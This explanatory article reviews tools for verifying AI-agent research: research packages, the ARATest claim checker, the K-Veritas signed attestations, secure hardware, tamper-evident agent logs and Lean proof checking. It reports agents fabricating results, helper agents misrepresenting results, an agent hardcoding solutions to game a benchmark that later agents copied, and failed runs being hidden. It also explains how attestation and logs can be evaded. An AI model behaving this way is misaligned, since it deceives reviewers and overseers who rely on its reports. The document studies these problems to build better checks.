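| logic | Claims, the experiments that test them, and what would disprove them | A beats the baseline on dataset D; a lead of zero or less would disprove this |
| src | Code, settings and software versions | The training program, and the reason for its learning rate |
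| trace | The history of the research, including failures | The 39 versions of A that the agent discarded |
| evidence | Exact results and logs | The accuracy of every run |

How much code the src folder holds depends on the type of contribution. If the contribution is an algorithm, the folder can hold just the core of the program, and whoever reruns the experiment has an agent write the rest. If the contribution is the engineering, as with a fast GPU kernel, the folder holds all the code, with an index that links each file to the claims it supports.

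The trace folder stores the project's history as a branching tree of questions, decisions, experiments, dead ends and changes of direction. The entry for each dead end records what the researchers expected, how the attempt failed and what they learned. Liu and colleagues kept such a record of their own project. One entry describes an attempt to raise agents' scores on questions about failed experiments by cutting unnecessary code from the packages. They expected the scores to rise to about 80 percent, but they stayed at 57.5 percent.

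The package links every claim to the experiments that support it and every experiment to the claims it tests. A simple program can therefore reject a package if a claim cites an experiment that doesn't exist. None of the 30 packages that Liu and colleagues built for their tests passed this check on the first attempt, but all passed within three rounds of corrections.

Because the results have their own folder, a conference can hide them from an agent that is checking the claims. The agent would get the code and a description of each experiment. The description may say that A should beat the baseline, but not by how much. Baek and Pradel hid the digits in their tables for the same reason, to keep an agent from copying the expected results.

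### Recording the work as it happens

Few researchers would fill in all these files by hand, so Liu and colleagues wrote instructions, called the Live Research Manager, that any general-purpose coding agent can load. At the end of each working session, the agent reviews the conversation, the program output and the changes to the code, and picks out events worth keeping. It labels each one to show whether the researcher stated it, the AI suggested it, the AI carried it out, or the researcher revised an AI suggestion. An AI suggestion keeps its label until the researcher explicitly confirms it.

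Some observations are too vague to file right away, such as a hunch that a higher learning rate makes training unstable. The agent sets these aside until something settles them, such as an experimental result or the researcher starting to rely on the idea. If a new observation contradicts an old one, the agent flags both and asks the researcher to decide.

A research package gives an auditor much more to check than a paper would, but the agent that did the work usually decides what to record, so failed runs can still be left out. The design also assumes that a researcher is present to confirm or reject decisions, so an agent working alone would have to make many of them itself.

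For finished papers, an agent follows a second set of instructions to build the package from the PDF, the code and any other available material. The package can't include details that aren't in any of those sources.

### Does the package make results easier to reproduce?

Liu and colleagues tested this on 15 PaperBench papers with public code. They gave ten tasks per paper to two copies of the same agent, based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. One copy had the package, and the other had the paper and its code. Another Claude model graded the work against 1,743 of the experts' requirements without being told which copy had produced it. Hard tasks counted three times as much as easy ones.

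The success rate was 64.4 percent with the package, compared with 57.4 percent with the paper and code. The package's advantage grew from 4.9 points on easy tasks to 8.5 on hard ones. For one paper, the agent with the package rewrote the software using a different library, which cut its GPU memory use from 30.8 to 1.8 gigabytes, and trained 17 models. The other agent struggled to get the original software working and made only three training attempts.

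However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the format, because the packages also contained more information. An agent had compiled them from the paper, the code and the experts' list of requirements, which was also the basis for the grades. A package recorded during the research might include the same details, since researchers know their own settings, but Liu and colleagues didn't test any packages recorded that way.

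The evidence for the improvement is also weaker than it first appears. Liu and colleagues report that the package won on eight papers, lost on two and tied on five, with a p-value of 0.028. But in the appendix's score table, the agent without the package is ahead on five papers, including one that the text describes as a clear win for the package. The unweighted averages in that table are 61.6 and 56.0 percent, and the same statistical test on its scores gives a p-value of about 0.12. The papers may be weighted differently in the overall figures, but that wouldn't explain why the text and table differ on which agent won.

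The package didn't stop agents from inventing results either. The grader caught one case in the 15 runs with the package and two in the 15 without it. In the case with the package, the agent reported identical accuracy for every configuration. That agent had access to the evidence folder because Liu and colleagues had masked the expected numbers only in the task instructions. The test therefore can't show how well withholding the results works.

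Even with the package, agents fell more than a third short of full marks, so their failures would be weak evidence against a paper.

### How records of failure can hold an agent back

Liu and colleagues analysed 24,008 attempts by AI agents at tasks collected by METR. Attempts that fell short of the task's reference score accounted for 90 percent of the total cost. If later agents could read what had failed, they might avoid repeating it.

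To test this, the researchers gave agents five open-ended programming tasks from RE-Bench, METR's benchmark of AI research work. In each comparison, two agents started from the official solution and had eight hours to try to beat it. One had a description written like a paper, and the other had a package that included records of earlier attempts. The researchers removed every attempt that had beaten the official solution, so neither agent could copy a better answer.

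The agent with the records made useful progress sooner on all five tasks. It finished ahead on three and behind on two. Each agent ran only once per task, so chance could account for some of these differences.

In one task, someone had scrambled the 50,257 rows of a language model's vocabulary table, and the agent had to restore the model's performance. The agent without records tried to work out the original order. It gave up when its answer used only 43 different rows, then tried again the same way five and a half hours later. The agent with records never tried this approach because its records showed that it didn't work.

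On another task, the records seem to have done harm. The agents had to speed up a GPU program that adds a long list of numbers under certain conditions. The numbers were all between −10 and 9, so each could fit in one byte instead of four. The agent without records noticed this after 48 minutes and cut the data moving through memory from about 2 gigabytes to half a gigabyte. The agent with records briefly had the same idea but never tried it. It kept refining a design recommended in the records.

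With an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent with records won both tasks it had lost with Sonnet 4.6. Liu and colleagues conclude that records help most when an agent couldn't have found a better approach by itself. They suggest noting which model produced each record, so that stronger agents can discount old failures.

In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that an experiment can fail because of contamination or faulty equipment, so agents shouldn't abandon an idea just because someone recorded a failure. They also want research packages to accompany readable reports, not replace them. Human experts may be unable to follow long agent logs, which would make the research harder to oversee.

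Agents can also pick up questionable shortcuts from records. One of the three tasks that the agent with records won was to write a program that gets an old model, GPT-3.5, to solve 165 programming problems. An earlier agent had bypassed GPT-3.5 by writing solutions itself and storing them in the program, and the package included this as a recommendation. Within ten minutes, the new agent was planning to do the same. After four and a half hours, its program solved 78 problems, compared with 21 for the official solution. The agent without records found the trick only after six and a half hours. Liu and colleagues count this as a success for the package, but the score is no longer a good measure of how well the program uses GPT-3.5. Vaid's experiments, in which agents copied cheats from their teammates, suggest that shared records could spread such tricks quickly.

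### AI reviewers that find faults but inflate grades

Liu and colleagues also built an AI reviewer that reads a package and grades how well its evidence supports its claims. To test it, they planted five errors in each of 23 packages. The reviewer found every claim that cited a nonexistent experiment, was too broad for its evidence, or recommended an approach listed as a dead end. It found only 22 percent of the experiments linked to a nonexistent claim.

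The reviewer's scores were less reliable. In 17 of the 23 packages, it rounded its overall score up just enough to recommend acceptance, even though all of them contained planted errors. The researchers suggest that language models should list faults and a fixed program should decide whether to accept.

### Turning a claim into a test

ARATest does not let the language model decide whether a claim holds. *From Prose to Properties* (He, Liu and Chen, 2026) adapts property-based testing, which programmers use to check software. A programmer states something that should always be true, such as that reversing a list twice gives back the original list. The computer then generates many lists and looks for one that breaks the rule. A research claim is also meant to hold across a set of cases, but it is usually written in ordinary prose, which leaves room for argument about what would count against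 it.

To become a test, a claim needs three commitments:

- which cases count, such as the datasets the claim covers;
- which quantities to compare, such as the accuracy of A and of the baseline;
- which relation must be true, such as "greater than", and in how many of the cases.

In symbols, P picks out the cases, O reads the quantities from each case, and Q is the relation those quantities should satisfy. The test checks whether Q(O(x)) is true for every case x that satisfies P. A research agent would write P, O and Q in a short file when it states the claim. A fixed program then checks the claim, so the same evidence always gets the same verdict.

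He and colleagues illustrate this with a paper about image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Researchers want to predict how accurate a classifier will be on unfamiliar kinds of images. The usual predictor is top-1 accuracy, the share of familiar images that the classifier labels correctly. The paper proposes a different one, LCA distance, which measures how serious the classifier's mistakes are. Confusing two breeds of dog counts as a smaller mistake than confusing a dog with a teapot. The paper claims that LCA distance is the better predictor on four named datasets, and reports these correlations with accuracy on each:

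| Dataset | LCA distance | Top-1 accuracy | Does the claim cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-S | 0.903 | 0.275 | Yes |
| ImageNet-R | 0.883 | 0.140 | Yes |
| ImageNet-A | 0.839 | 0.094 | Yes |
| ObjectNet | 0.956 | 0.522 | Yes |
| ImageNet-v2 | 0.582 | 0.980 | No |

The cases are the first four datasets, the quantities are the two correlations, and the relation is that the first correlation must be greater than the second. This is true on all four datasets, so the claim holds. The order reverses on ImageNet-v2, but the claim explicitly excludes that dataset, so ARATest records the reversal as a documented boundary. If the claim had covered all datasets of this type, the ImageNet-v2 result would have refuted it.

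A claim that a relation is true in every case gets one of three verdicts. It **holds** if the relation is true in all cases and is **violated** if the relation is false in at least one. It is **inconclusive** if no case fails but the program can't decide at least one. Some claims require only a minimum number of successes, such as "A wins on at least three of five datasets". That claim holds once three datasets clearly pass, and it is violated if fewer than three would pass even if every undecided dataset did.

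Rounding is the usual reason the program can't decide a case. If a table gives both methods 91.3 percent, either could be slightly ahead. If it gives 91.4 and 91.3, ARATest counts the first as higher, because rounding can't reverse the order of two numbers. This comparison doesn't test for statistical significance, so a lead of 0.1 points passes even if accuracy varies by a whole point from run to run, unless the claim also covers that variation.

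### From 243 claims to 40 verdicts

He and colleagues tried ARATest on all 243 claims in 33 existing packages, most of them built from PaperBench papers. Before seeing any verdict, an AI agent wrote a test for each claim or explained why it couldn't. A separate AI session then checked whether each test matched the whole claim and not just an easier part of it.

| Stage | Claims | Share of all claims |
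|---|---|---|
| In the 33 packages | 243 | 100% |
| Turned into a faithful test and bound to evidence | 54 | 22.2% |
| Decided | 40 | 16.5% |
| Held | 32 | 13.2% |
| Violated | 8 | 3.3% |

The other 14 of the 54 testable claims were inconclusive, half of them because of rounding. One paper reports a gain of 21.8 points, from 57.3 to 79.1. Each score could be off by up to 0.05, so the true gain could be anywhere from 21.7 to 21.9, and the program can't confirm that it rounds to 21.8. Authors could avoid this by publishing unrounded results.

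The share of testable claims would probably be lower for new papers, because the researchers developed ARATest on these same 243 claims. They also have a stake in the approach. Jiachen Liu was first author on the paper that proposed the package and co-wrote ARATest, and both teams evaluated tools built around their own format. AI systems wrote and reviewed the tests, and no independent person checked their work.

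### What caused the eight violations

Two of the eight violations came from published papers whose text contradicts their tables. Both author teams have confirmed the errors, and He and colleagues found no earlier report of either.

One paper presents APT, a method for making language models smaller while fine-tuning them, and reports that it trains the RoBERTa model 8.4 times as fast as a rival method. But the paper's table gives training times of 5,128.3 for the rival and 592.1 for APT, a ratio of 8.66, which would round to 8.7. The 8.4 matches a less precise table in an early version of the paper, so the authors apparently updated the table but not the stated speedup.

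The other paper, about combining several answers from a language model, reports that one method improved scores on two sets of maths questions by 3.14 and 0.97 points, but the averages from its table are 2.44 and 0.91. The numbers in the text seem to belong to another method in the paper.

Neither error overturns a main finding. APT is faster on RoBERTa than reported, and the gains on maths questions are smaller but still positive. Such errors are easy to miss because the number in the text doesn't appear in the table, so a reader would have to do the division to notice them. They resemble the misplaced numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found in agent-written papers.

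Two more violations were smaller mismatches in the original sources, one of them in a table caption. The remaining four came from the packages. While building them, an AI agent had swapped two column headings in one table and turned two cautious claims into strict ones. The fourth violation involved a claim that came from the package's own analysis, not from a paper.

Half of the violations were therefore not evidence against the original research. A conference that automatically rejected papers with a "violated" verdict would have rejected some of them because of mistakes in the conversion. To help find such mistakes, ARATest saves the values behind each violation, so anyone can recompute the verdict from them without the rest of the package.

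### Planted errors and the AI judges that missed them

He and colleagues also compared ARATest with language models as judges. They created 553 faults by changing numbers in the results tables of two packages so that a claim became false, for example by swapping the scores of the new method and the baseline. ARATest and two judges, both using OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, received the same numbers and the same precise statement of the claim. One judge also had a calculator.

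| | ARATest | AI judge | AI judge with calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | 553 of 553 | 342 of 553 | 319 of 553 |
| Correct verdicts | 504 of 504 | 458 of 504 | 385 of 504 |
| False alarms on valid claims | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Average time per check | 1.7 seconds | 15.1 seconds | 16.8 seconds |

A judge was credited with finding a fault only if it named a comparison that the fault had affected. In 127 of its 211 misses, the judge without a calculator correctly rejected the claim but named a different failed comparison, so it recognised false claims more often than the first row suggests. However, 485 of the 504 sets of evidence contradicted the claim, so a judge that always answered "violated" would have been right 96 percent of the time.

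Some of the mistakes were very basic, such as the judge accepting that 84.75 was at least as good as 84.77. The judges were also inconsistent. When He and colleagues asked five times about the same evidence, the first judge gave the same verdict every time in 396 of the 504 cases, and the one with the calculator did so in only 259. The calculator didn't help much because the judge rarely used it, and when it did, the extra text usually pushed the request over a length limit.

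ARATest's perfect score is less impressive than it looks because every method was told exactly which numbers to compare. Translating a claim into such a comparison is the difficult step, and any correct program can then determine which number is smaller. The result is a good reason to let a program do the arithmetic, but it doesn't show how often an AI agent would translate a new claim correctly.

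### Why most claims could not become tests

ARATest could not fully test 189 of the 243 claims. He and colleagues give these main reasons:

| Reason | Claims |
|---|---|
| The claim needs a different method of verification | 123 |
| The meaning of the claim is unclear | 49 |
| The evidence is missing or unusable | 16 |
| The test needs an experiment that nobody had run | 1 |

Some claims are theorems, which need a proof. Others explain why a method works, and comparing numbers in a table can't settle that. Developers could add tests for some of the rest, such as claims about correlations or growth rates. ARATest also can't read numbers from graphs or compare numbers in different tables.

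When the researchers sorted 136 of the claims by type, 75 percent fitted one of the patterns that ARATest can check against published results, such as "A is better than B on every dataset". But fitting a pattern is not enough to make a claim testable, because a full test has to cover every number and condition in the claim, and many claims combine several. Even the claim about LCA distance has another part, that its correlations exceed 0.7 on all four datasets.

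Requiring authors to publish more data would have helped with only 16 of the 189 claims. Requiring them to say exactly what they mean might help more, since unclear meaning was the obstacle for 49. An agent could do this when it first states a claim, while it still has the experiment and its results at hand.

### What "holds" leaves unproved

When ARATest reads stored results, a verdict of "holds" means only that the claim agrees with those results. A claim that rests on invented numbers or leaked test labels can therefore still receive this verdict.

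The verdict also depends on which cases are tested, so an author can make a claim pass by leaving out the datasets where it fails. There may be a good scientific reason to exclude ImageNet-v2 from the claim about LCA distance, but the test would give the same verdict if there were none. He et al. acknowledge this weakness. ARATest records what each test covers, but a reviewer still has to notice what is missing.

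A violation is more durable than a confirmation. A claim that A wins on every dataset can hold on four datasets and fail on the fifth, and after that loss no number of further wins can make it true.

ARATest can also go beyond stored results by having an agent rerun the original code and apply the same test to the new numbers. In six such reruns, which used the code of two published papers, four tests held and two were inconclusive.

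One of the inconclusive tests involved MMD-FUSE, a statistical method for deciding whether two sets of data differ. The paper gives one value for a setting called the temperature, but the released code uses another, a mismatch no one could have found by reading the stored results. With the paper's value, the method detected a difference 4.15 percentage points less often than with the code's (95 percent confidence interval, 3.0 to 5.3). The researchers had decided beforehand that a change of less than 5 points wouldn't matter. Because the interval extends past 5, they could not tell whether this change mattered.

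In ARATest, a new run that contradicts a claim is a reason to investigate, not a refutation, because the agent may have run the wrong experiment. Unsupervised testing was also unreliable. Only seven of the 60 runs that He and colleagues scheduled for three papers produced complete reports. Those reports gave 11 verdicts, six "holds" and five inconclusive. Four of the reports that supported a claim were about MMD-FUSE, and in three of them the agent reused a random seed or data order already recorded in the package, so it mostly repeated an old result.

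## Signed records that tie reported numbers to a run

Neither a "holds" verdict from ARATest nor a successful rerun shows that the reported experiment took place. This matters most when nobody can repeat the work, for instance because training took weeks on a cluster or a company has withdrawn the model the experiment used.

Restricted data causes the same problem. In *TRACE*, a presentation on certifying computations in the social sciences, Vilhuber (2026) reports that 62 percent of the 384 papers assessed by the American Economic Association's data editor in 2025 used data with access restrictions. The association's team got private access in 45 percent of those cases. About a third of all the papers therefore used data that even the team could not get.

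Keita and Homan want conferences to require an attestation, which is a signed record of what a computation did and printed, made by a party other than the author. Their goal, which they call "experiment nonrepudiation", is that authors can't later alter or deny the record of what their experiment produced. In computer security, nonrepudiation means that the sender of a message can't later deny having sent it.

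### How a run becomes a signed record

To show that this is feasible, Keita and Homan built a tool called K-Veritas. To use it, an author adds a short prefix to the command that starts the experiment, without changing the code. While the experiment runs, K-Veritas copies everything the experiment prints, picks out the reported metrics and regularly measures processor, memory and GPU activity.

K-Veritas then computes hashes, which are short strings of characters calculated from files. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. K-Veritas hashes the code before and after the run, along with the output, metrics and hardware readings, and combines everything into a single 64-character hash.

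It sends only this hash to an outside service, which signs it with a private key that the author never holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but that key can't create signatures. If method A's author later changes 94.1 percent to 95.1 percent in the record, the hash changes and the signature no longer matches it.

K-Veritas is one possible design. Keita and Homan list six properties that any such system must have:

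| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Passivity | The recorder doesn't change the experiment |
| Data blindness | The recorder may note the size and structure of the dataset but never accesses the data |
| Execution-binding | The record links the numbers to one particular run, with hardware activity that fits the claim |
| Tamper-evidence | Any change to the record invalidates the signature |
| Author-key separation | A party with no stake in the paper's acceptance holds the signing key |
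| Independent verifiability | Anyone can check the record without trusting the author |

Let C be the computation, m the numbers in the record, and d = H(code, settings, hardware, output, m, readings) the combined hash. The service returns the signature σ = Sign(sk, d), where sk is its private key. A reader recomputes d from the record and accepts the record if Verify(pk, d, σ) = 1, where pk is the public key. The protocol must ensure that whenever a reader accepts a record, C printed m, except with negligible probability. This guarantee holds only against the attackers the protocol covers, and a purely software system doesn't cover an author who tampers with the operating system or the hardware.

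### The record of a small training run

One public K-Veritas record comes from a reproduction of llama2.c, a published program for training small language models. The run trained a model with 15 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of short stories. These are some of the fields:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Duration | 2 hours 23 minutes |
| Error on training text | 1.1897 after 14,000 steps |
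| Error on unseen text | 1.1907 after 14,000 steps |
| Random seed | 1337, printed in the first line of output |
| Runs | 1 started, 1 kept, 0 failed |
| Hardware activity | 7,200 readings; GPU use peaked at 99 percent |
| Code | 66 files tracked, none changed by the end |
| Data | 50 files withheld, but their hashes included |
| Coherence | 0.50, rated "coherent" |

Someone who doubts the reported error of 1.1907 can read the code that ran and check that the number appears in the signed output and that the GPU was busy at some point in the run. If the authors release the withheld data, the hashes will show whether it is the data they used. The coherence score measures whether the hardware readings rise and fall together, as they should if they all reflect one computation.

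However, Keita and Homan describe one reading a second, which would give 8,580 readings for a run of this length instead of 7,200. Another of their records has 3,136 readings for a run of 5 minutes 15 seconds, or about ten a second. The tool may vary its rate or cap the number of readings it keeps, but a reader can't tell from the count how evenly they cover the run.

A third record has a valid signature but proves little. It covers an evaluation that lasted 1.8 seconds, with 0.0 seconds of processor time and no GPU use. K-Veritas reported that it had too few readings to assess coherence. A script that only printed the two reported scores would have left much the same hardware trace, so a reader would have to examine the code to rule that out. The evaluation is easy to rerun if its inputs are available. But if those inputs came from weeks of earlier training, the signed record covers only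 the last step.

### What the scheme stops, and what it misses

The scheme works best against results that an author changes after the run or invents, because they won't match the signed record. The signature covers the output, so altering the log afterwards fails too.

Someone still has to notice the disagreement, and a number that an agent copied from the wrong signed run will have a valid record behind it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that tests whether the words around a number fit the result it supposedly came from. Human annotators could trace 78 of the 85 numbers that the program certified. But it certified only about a quarter of the numbers it checked, and the annotators could trace most of the others too. A conference could therefore use such a program to clear numbers, but could not treat a lack of certification as grounds for accusing authors.

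Hidden runs are harder to prevent. K-Veritas registers every run with the service when it ends, including failed ones, and the report gives the total. That total would expose an author who ran forty versions of method A through the tool and published one, but not an author who tried all forty without the tool and then repeated the winner, with its lucky seed, under K-Veritas. A single recorded run can also contain many experiments, since the command may start a script that trains one model after another. Keita and Homan acknowledge that their scheme reduces selective reporting but doesn't eliminate it.

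Signed records make fake computation more expensive. The hardware readings will expose a program that prints invented scores while the GPU sits idle, but they may miss one that keeps the GPU busy with irrelevant work. Keita and Homan reply that such a cheat "is doing most of the work of real research", but this seems wrong, because the hard part of research is finding a method that works, and a fake needs only the computing time. The deterrent is therefore strong for a claim about a month of training on a thousand GPUs and weak for the cheap experiments in most agent-written papers so far.

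The scheme does not catch an author who controls the machine at a deeper level. A modified operating system, a virtual machine or altered firmware (the built-in software that runs the hardware) can report GPU activity that never happened. The observer program can also be altered, because it runs on the author's computer, and the service signs a hash without seeing the data behind it. Unless the service can recognise a genuine copy of the observer, an altered copy could request a signature for a run that never took place. Keita and Homan say that under their scheme a cheat must run real computation or compromise the core of the operating system, but this claim may overstate the difficulty.

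Finally, anyone who stole the service's signing key could produce valid records for anything, and readers would have reason to doubt every record signed with that key. Changing keys regularly and spreading the work over several independent services would limit the damage.

### Secure hardware

Keita and Homan plan to address compromised machines with secure hardware. Some processors can run a program in an isolated area with encrypted memory that the rest of the computer can't read or change. The chip then signs a statement of what it loaded, using a key its owner can't extract.

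Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used Amazon's version of this to run standard tests on a compressed Llama 3.1 model and designed a public log for the results. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on a similar processor without the protection and $0.12 on a GPU. The protected run was therefore about 48 times as expensive as the GPU run. The paper's introduction gives 21.7 times, but in its cost table that is the ratio for the unprotected processor. Running without a GPU raised the cost about 22-fold, and adding the protection slightly more than doubled it again.

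Newer hardware removes much of that overhead. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) used an Nvidia GPU with built-in protection and covered training as well as testing. Attestation added less than 11 percent overhead to common operations. The baseline was the same work on the same secure hardware without attestation, so the figure excludes any overhead from the protection itself.

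Such systems usually attest only to what the machine loaded at the start. If an attacker exploits a bug in a machine-learning library and swaps the model halfway through, the signed statement will still look valid. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, November 2026) presents a system that also monitors the run. It checks the program's writes to memory and marks the record if anything other than the requested operation wrote to the output. Predictions took 1.07 times as long with a decision tree and 2.13 times as long with a small neural network. Both models are tiny, and the test didn't include training.

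A zero-knowledge proof establishes mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing the data, and it wouldn't require trust in a chip maker. But Chantasantitam and colleagues cite overheads of 518 to 4,200 times the training time for logistic regression, one of the simplest models in use. That rules it out for the long training runs where attestation would be most useful.

Spot checks are a compromise that takes less computation. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a system in which an ordinary GPU does the heavy computation and a small secure processor recomputes a random sample of it. If an author fakes 300 steps and the processor rechecks 1 percent of all steps, the chance of catching at least one fake is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. An author who faked only five steps would probably not be caught, though five steps may not be enough to change the result.

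Secure hardware offers weaker protection when the person who might cheat owns the machine. The Hacker News (2025) reported that researchers had extracted secret keys from up-to-date Intel and AMD systems by inspecting a server's memory traffic, and could use the keys to undermine Nvidia's protection too. *PAL\*M* excludes physical attacks from its guarantees, which is reasonable for a rented machine in a guarded data centre but not for a computer in the author's own laboratory. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) says that hardware attestation "moves the trust question rather than dissolving it", since readers must now trust the chip's manufacturer.

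### Letting the operator of the machine sign

A simpler solution is to run the experiment on a machine that the author doesn't control. TRACE, a separate project, takes this approach. The organisation that runs the computer, such as a university or a data centre, records which files were on it before and after the run and signs the record. *TROV* (Li, McPhillips and colleagues, 2025) contrasts TRACE with methods that repeat the computation.

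According to Vilhuber, the organisation's signature means only that it affirms having followed its stated process. Its record can show that the supplied code created a results file that wasn't there before, but not that the package is complete or the analysis correct. He estimates that 20 to 40 percent of the economics association's submissions would suit SIVACOR, the project's working system.

Signed records could suit research agents well, because many already run on rented or institutional machines whose operators could do the signing. A record would be weaker evidence if the company that sells the agent also ran the machine and signed it, because the signer would then have a stake in the result.

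### Recording what an agent did

Keita and Homan extend their proposal from experiments to the actions of AI agents. Before a session starts, someone chooses a rule D for which actions count, such as running commands, writing files and starting helper agents. For every action x that counts (D(x) = 1), the log must contain an entry that fixes which agent acted, the action's inputs and outputs, and its place in the session.

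The entries form a chain. The fifth entry, e₅, has the link ℓ₅ = Hash(e₅ ‖ ℓ₄), which is the hash of that entry joined to the previous link. Deleting or changing an entry therefore alters every later link, including the last one, which the outside service signs. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes a shadow evaluation in which helper agents misrepresented results five times. The names in a chain of this kind would show which helper was responsible.

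But a chain protects only the records in it. If an agent runs a failed experiment and never logs it, the chain is still unbroken and the signature still valid. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a system for tamper-evident agent logs, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a log kept in-house may reveal tampering but still requires readers to trust the operator.

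Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that showing a log is complete requires a second record that the agent doesn't write. Zhao's example is a firm that claims a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's log alone can't prove this, because it might omit an email. An auditor also needs the log of the mail gateway that every email must pass through, and the approvals held on a separate server. For a research agent, the equivalent of the gateway log might be the GPU provider's bill. If the provider charged for 40 training jobs and the agent logged one, the log is missing 39 jobs that need an explanation.

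K-Veritas aims for a complete log by intercepting each action and writing the log entry before letting the action proceed. This works if nothing can bypass the interception, but it covers only what D covers. An agent that runs one command to start a script may produce a single entry, even if the script trains forty models. The interception also runs on the operator's machine, so a compromised machine is as much of a problem here as it is for experiments.

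### Objections to mandatory attestation

Keita and Homan propose starting with voluntary attestations and a badge, then expecting attestations, and finally rejecting or closely examining empirical papers that lack them. They think this would take three to eight years.

One objection is the extra work. They reply that adding a prefix to a command takes about as much effort as adding a logging library. That is plausible for authors, but conferences would have more to do. One record in the K-Veritas registry consists of 22 reports. If each of the nearly 29,000 submissions to this year's AAAI conference needed that many, the organisers would have to match about 638,000 reports with the papers. A program can check the signatures quickly, but matching numbers to claims is much harder, as Alfaqeeh and colleagues' results show.

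Critics also say that determined cheats will get around the system. Keita and Homan agree, but argue that it is still worth making fabrication require more than a text editor. The case for signed records may be stronger for agents than for people, because many of the false numbers in agents' papers come from mix-ups or from failed runs that the agent covered up, not from elaborate forgery. A signed record would expose many of these. It would do less against an agent that set out to deceive, since an agent can write a convincing fake program with very little effort.

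Companies may not want to reveal their hardware or methods. Keita and Homan would let them submit a minimal record with only the final metrics, times, software versions and random seeds. This is their weakest reply, because one of their six requirements is that a record show substantial computation took place, and a minimal record can't show that without hardware readings. It would still stop a company from changing its numbers later, but it shouldn't earn the same badge as a full record.

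The most serious objection, as Keita and Homan recognise, is that whoever runs the signing service would gain power over which results count as legitimate. They want an independent non-profit to maintain the standard and several competing services to operate under it. They also say attestations should only inform reviewers, so that a paper without one could still be accepted. This is hard to reconcile with the last stage of their plan, in which conferences could reject unattested papers without review.

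Some claims may not need a central signer. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) attaches to each hardware benchmark result a hash of the record behind it and whatever check that kind of result allows, so a reader needs only the paper's own archive to verify it. Some calculations have a quick mathematical test of whether the answer is right. These tests also guard against faulty chips, which a signature can't do. In large data centres, roughly one processor core in a thousand silently gives wrong answers. But where no such test exists, an author could invent the whole archive and hash it correctly.

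Keita and Homan also have a stake in the outcome, since they built the tool their proposal would make useful. They called K-Veritas "a testbed, not the answer" in an early version of their paper, but the official tool in a later one. They say nobody owns shares in it and the protocol is open to other implementations. The registry held 43 records when they wrote. There seems to be no independent study of how easily K-Veritas can be fooled or how often it flags honest work. Before making attestations compulsory, a conference could commission a study in which one team submits a mixture of genuine and faked runs and another tries to tell them apart using only the signed records.

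## Machine-checked proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and other results

A mathematical proof doesn't need a signed record of where it came from. If an agent tries 40 proofs of a theorem and publishes the one that works, the 39 failures don't weaken it. Running the artifact can settle the claim, because readers only have to check the proof itself. A computer can now do that even when the proof is too long for anyone to read.

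### How Lean checks a proof

The most popular tool for this among mathematicians is Lean, which Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, describes as both a programming language and a proof assistant. A Lean proof looks like a short program. Here is a two-line example, adapted from Sonny, in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*:

```
theorem demo : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
#print axioms demo
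```

In the first line, the statement comes before the `:=` and the proof after it. The proof, `rfl`, means the two sides are equal by definition. Lean works out 2 + 2 from its definition of addition, gets 4 and accepts the theorem. If the line had 5 in place of 4, Lean would report an error. The second line tells Lean to list the axioms the proof relies on, meaning statements that Lean accepts without proof. This proof relies on none.

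Longer proofs often include commands that make Lean search for some of the steps. Bugs in the search programs do little harm, because every proof the programs find must pass through the kernel, a small program that checks each step against fixed logical rules. A reader has to trust the kernel but not the agent that wrote the proof.

Lean proofs can build on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems that Lean has already checked. Formal proofs used to take a great deal of work to write. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

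### How outsiders checked the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is that all zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2, apart from the "trivial" ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it came with a four-page note but no paper.

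The next day, the people behind Lean and its library certified the proof as correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons:

| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement right? | It is Mathlib's own statement, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
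| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's statement and found them identical |
| Is the proof valid? | Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it |

The first answer is unusually strong because neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted the statement to suit their argument. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described it more than a year before the proof.

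Repeating the last check takes minutes. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) provides the exported proof as a 62-gigabyte file. The file contains only data, so a checker can read it without running any of Claude's code. The independent checker nanoda accepted it in 28 minutes on a large server, and another, con-leche, took just over three minutes.

An older version of con-leche returned no verdict because it didn't support one construction in the proof. Sutherland recorded this as "declined", not as a rejection. An artifact standard similarly needs to distinguish untested claims from contradicted ones.

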